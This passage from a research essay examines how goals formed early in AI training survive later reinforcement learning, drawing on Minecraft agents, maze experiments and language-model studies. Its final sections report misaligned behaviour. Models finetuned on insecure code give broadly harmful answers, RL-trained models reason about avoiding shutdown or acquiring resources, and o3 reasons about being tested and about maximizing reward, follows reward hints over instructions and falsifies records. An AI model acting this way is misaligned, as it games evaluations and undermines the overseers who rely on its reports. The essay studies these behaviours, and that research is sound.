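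The agents had repeated setbacks during the run. They died 605 times, and 22 percent of their programs ended in an error. One agent burned to death while carrying blaze powder, an ingredient of the twelve Eyes of Ender that open the portal to the dragon's world. Another agent later drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes. Players who die in Minecraft come back to life, and the drowned agent and a teammate each told a third agent where the Eyes were and when they would disappear. The third agent recovered them with two and a half minutes left.

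The dragon itself took nearly 14 hours, partly because crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing it. Most guides to the game mention this, but the agents took several hours to act on it. One of them then worked out how to destroy the crystals without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt to climb beside each pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down. At one point the dragon got stuck, and all four agents, which normally tried to stay alive, jumped into the void and died so that it would reset. Human players use the same jump for a different purpose, as a shortcut home.

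They kept working toward the same outcome after losing supplies, meeting unexpected obstacles and seeing their first plans fail. That meets the behavioral definition of a goal far more clearly than anything VPT did. They also largely stopped once they had succeeded. They wrote about 100 programs an hour before the dragon died and 56 in roughly a day afterward, but Faldor and colleagues don't say why.

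This goal came from the instruction, not from the people who wrote the model's training text. Many of those people play Minecraft to build castles or explore caves, and a different instruction could presumably have sent the agents to do either. Their writing seems to have given the model knowledge of the game and the ability to turn a stated goal into steps.

The comparison with VPT isn't entirely fair. The Gemini agents acted by writing programs and reading text, so they didn't have to recognize a tree on a screen or drag items with a mouse. Their software reported the exact position of blocks, even behind solid rock, and planned walking routes for them. The agents also played on Easy difficulty. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, though they mention that a Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools had also killed the dragon a month earlier. Gemini 4 Argon had been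 trained further after pretraining, so the run doesn't show how much it learned by imitating text and how much later training added.

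## Whether goals learned early survive later training

OpenAI trained the diamond agent first on recordings and then on rewards. Developers train language models in much the same way, starting with text. If the first stage gives a network a goal, the second could preserve it, erase it or change how new goals form. The best-controlled evidence comes from small games in which researchers chose every goal.

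### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues used RL to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, but they could always reach it by going right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

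The researchers then made the end wall passable. Their agents had two parts, a policy that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin in a single training run.

Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins throughout it. These agents had only one stage of training, so the results show how the wrong goal can form but not what later training does to it.

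### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young added a second stage of training in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents see a maze of 8 by 8 squares and have to reach an object in it. An agent earns 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other move. The object is a black, blue or red cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which makes twelve possibilities. The researchers trained one agent on each object, then trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted 3 million moves, with a new maze for every game.

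To find out what an agent had come to value, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first, if either, in each of 100 games. For these tests, they added a new color and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 pairs. The agents' basic training had not taught them how to choose between two objects, so their choices might have been erratic.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers scored every object using three-quarters of the pairs, much as chess federations rate players, and then predicted the agent's choices in the remaining pairs. Excluding near ties, the predictions matched the agent's preference 89.7 percent of the time. This average includes 190 agents from a later experiment, whose training mazes could contain a second, worthless object.

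Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and diamond-shaped ones.

When the two goals shared a color or shape, the agents valued that feature more but learned less about the new goal's other feature. For example, an agent trained on another red shape before red crosses could already find its new target by looking for red, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

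These agents fit the behavioral definition of a goal better than the cloned VPT models do. Each maze requires a different route, so an agent that keeps reaching blue diamonds can't be repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

### How one value can block another

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients, which resembles a psychological theory of how animals learn associations. The model describes each agent by a few numbers for how much it values each color and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, and the agent is more likely to go for objects with higher values.

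The model then simulates training. Practice on an object raises its value until it reaches a ceiling, and the increase is divided between color and shape according to how quickly the network learns about each. If learning about one feature has no effect on the others, the value of each feature f of the goal rises by

(C − v) · r_f / (r_color + r_shape)

Here C is the ceiling, v is the object's value before this stage of training, and r_f is how fast the network learns about feature f. Suppose the ceiling is 1, all values start at zero, and the network learns about crosses twice as fast as it learns about red or diamonds, which is roughly what the researchers found.

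| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the third row, diamonds keep their value because the second stage doesn't involve them. The red cross starts that stage with a value of 0.50 because it is red. Only 0.50 remains to be learned, so crosses end up with half the value they have in the first row. In the fourth row, the agent learns about crosses first, and they keep their full 0.67.

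The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. With 57 fitted parameters shared by all 298 agents, it predicted an agent's favorite 87.7 percent of the time. A version that used only the last stage of training was right 77.3 percent of the time, so the earlier stage clearly mattered. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, at 87.1 percent. Order can matter a lot for particular pairs of goals, but it explains little of the overall variation.

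The learning speeds probably don't carry over to other games. Shape usually influenced these agents more than color did, but Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in a different maze, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than the results for any single agent.

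### What the mazes suggest about VPT

The maze agents may have kept their first goals because those goals rarely hurt their performance in the second stage. An agent that still valued blue diamonds did just as well in a maze that contained only a red cross. In Brown and Young's model, a worthless object in the training maze changes this, because the agent earns more if it stops valuing that object.

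Minecraft is more like a maze full of worthless objects. The diamond agent could have hunted sheep or built houses during its training games, but each game lasted only ten minutes and neither activity earned a reward. RL would therefore have selected against such goals much more strongly than the second stage did in most of the mazes. This fits what Cai and colleagues found, which is that the diamond agent had lost most of the skills it didn't need. The KL penalty discouraged such changes, but it weakened as training went on.

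The blocking effect may be more relevant. The early-game model already attacked trees, so it could collect the rewards for logs without learning to value wood. If something like blocking happened, the agent would have kept attacking brown shapes under leaves, which might explain why it attacked villagers.

The biggest difference from VPT is that the maze agents learned their first goal from rewards. They pursued that single goal competently before the second stage began, whereas cloning many Minecraft players may have given VPT no goal that could survive. The maze agents also needed only a few moves to reach an object, while making a diamond pickaxe takes thousands. A closer test would first train an agent to imitate recordings of other agents walking to blue diamonds, then reward it for reaching red crosses. If it still preferred blue diamonds afterward, imitation alone would have produced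 a preference that could survive RL.

### Whether rewards add abilities or bring them out

Language models go through a similar sequence. After pretraining, developers often train them with RL on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). They varied the number of attempts allowed and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems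 than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that RL had made good solutions more likely without adding new ones.

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2 percent of the time, and RL changes these rates to 95 percent and 0.1 percent. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26 to about 48 percent, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 128 attempts falls from 92 to 12 percent. In the mixture formula, this change would mean giving more weight to some of the ways of writing the network had already learned.

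One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that RL helps however many attempts the model gets. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand, but only on a few of the hardest problems. On one test, the original model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RL-trained model on 23 of 25.

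The total number of solved problems can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, while the model lost the ability to solve others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary RL has trouble with such problems because a model that never gets a problem right has no successful attempt to learn from. The paper argues that presenting problems in a suitable order can get around this. There may still be limits. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a model rewarded only for final answers needs an exponential number of attempts to improve much on the original model.

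*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. During RL, models rely heavily on features they learned earlier, so they improve mostly on easy problems. They can learn to solve hard ones, but forget some easy ones in the process. On topics where they forget little, the new abilities show up in overall results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that RL changed models' answers but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that apparent conflicts often reflect how well the original model already suited the task. RL probably both teaches new abilities and reweights existing ones, with reweighting accounting for most of the improvement in the models studied.

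This dispute is about abilities, and resolving it wouldn't settle what happens to goals. A model could learn a new method of proof and use it only when asked. It could also learn no new abilities but use its old ones for a different purpose.

Task scores can easily miss a change in an agent's goals. In one test from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model had to reach a goal square in a grid that also contained a useless key. It reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it also picked up the key in 17 percent. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time.

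### A bad character from a narrow lesson

In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave language models a little extra training in writing computer code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of harmful behavior beyond the trained task emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a comparison in which the effect largely disappeared when the same faulty code was presented as material for a security course.

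The code was equally insecure in both cases, but the apparent reason for writing it differed. A model that had learned only a pattern of insecure code should have changed in the same way both times. The mixture formula may explain why it didn't. Someone who secretly puts security holes in another person's program is probably malicious in other ways, while a teacher who does it for a class probably isn't. Training on the secret version may therefore give more weight to the malicious writers the model learned to imitate in pretraining.

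*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports part of this account. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity, present before the harmful training, that was common to four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking this pattern during the harmful training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model that hadn't received that training produced misalignment of up to 45.4 percent. The misaligned character was therefore available before the harmful training, though this alone doesn't show that it came from pretraining.

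Two other studies connect emergent misalignment to pretraining more directly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity that questions produced in the original pretrained network to predict how misaligned a model's answers to them would be. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks to vary how much bad behavior a model saw in pretraining. For harder tasks, whether misbehavior spread after narrow training depended on this earlier exposure.

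Tice and colleagues gave harmful narrow training to all four of their models, including one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI and one pretrained on text that rarely mentioned AI. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. One possible reason is that their pretraining text still contained many descriptions of malicious people. The examples of well-behaved AI still influenced that model's choices after ordinary post-training, but they hadn't removed the malicious alternatives.

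### The same language model before and after reinforcement learning

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest language-model equivalent of the maze experiments. They first trained models to imitate survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions. They then retrained these models on new mixtures, using either more imitation or methods that reward preferred answers.

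A second round of imitation on a roughly even mixture removed the original leaning, however strong it was. RL was less dependable, and for some models no mixture of answers produced an even balance. This is possibly because this form of RL learns by comparing several answers from the same model, and there is little to compare if the model nearly always picks the same option. The diamond agent had a similar difficulty with actions that human players rarely took.

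An original leaning could also matter after later training had reversed it. In models with three stages of training, the researchers tried to reverse the final leaning with more imitation training. This changed 83 percent of the relevant answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic and 62 percent in models that had gone from Democratic to Republican, but only 25 to 28 percent in models whose first and last stages agreed. Survey answers aren't goals, and these leanings came from a short stage after pretraining, but the experiment shows that two models with the same current preferences can differ in how easily those preferences change.

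Later training can also weaken a value it doesn't target. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model trained on 3,000 invented documents about compassion for animals, which scored 60 percent on an English test of that compassion. The score fell to 36 percent after the model was trained to imitate helpful answers, but was 65 percent after it was trained to imitate answers to programming questions, not significantly different from the original score. On a multilingual version of the test, models trained with RL scored 15 percent after helpfulness training and 30 percent after programming training. The programming examples also improved the model's score on English questions about general moral reasoning, so the tests may partly measure how well a model explains itself.

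Pretraining can also influence the rewards. Developers often use a reward model, a language model trained on human judgments to score another model's answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained on the same human judgments but built from different pretrained networks, Llama and Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the models differed in how highly they ranked words about personal agency and words about connection with others. More data reduced the difference. VPT avoided this problem because its researchers wrote the rewards by hand.

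A common worry is that RL will make models pursue aims that help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used 76 scenarios to look for signs of this in successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model.

| Stage of training | Responses showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
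| After imitation of example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of RL | 46.1% |
| End of RL | 11.8% |

Comparing only the first and last versions would not have shown the rise. The decline also looks smaller when measured by the average score, which fell only from 0.30 to 0.22, than by the number of responses above a cutoff. Two AI judges agreed on just 55 percent of responses at the peak. The test also scores what a model writes, which may not match what it would pursue.

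*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports a different change in OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during part of its RL on difficult tasks, before any safety training. In safety tests, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. It also wrote more about how its answers would be graded, in tests of both safety and ability. In one run, it discussed which answer would "maximize final reward".

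In many of the safety tests, the model's rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high as before, although the researchers found no sign of the villainous character seen in emergent misalignment. In another set of tests, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a late version of the model was more likely than an early one to follow hints about what would earn a reward instead of direct instructions. Nobody knows whether the late version wanted reward for its own sake, wanted it for some other purpose or had only learned that thinking about graders works. Human text contains many examples of students guessing what an examiner wants, so RL may have strengthened a habit the model had already learned in pretraining.

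Safety training had mixed effects on this reasoning. In a test about falsifying records, the share of runs containing it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In a test with an impossible programming task, the share of runs with the reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the improvement in the first test came from better motives or from the model no longer writing down its thoughts about grading.

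*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a more direct test of what survives. Researchers would train one language model on human feedback about its conduct and then on rewards for completing tasks, train another in the reverse order, and vary the length of each stage. For a simplified learner that weighs all its past experience equally, the paper predicts that a disposition formed over n observations takes about n contrary ones to reverse, but that the first lapse typically comes after about √(2n log 2) decisions. If n is 10,000, the learner would probably lapse within the first 120 or so decisions.
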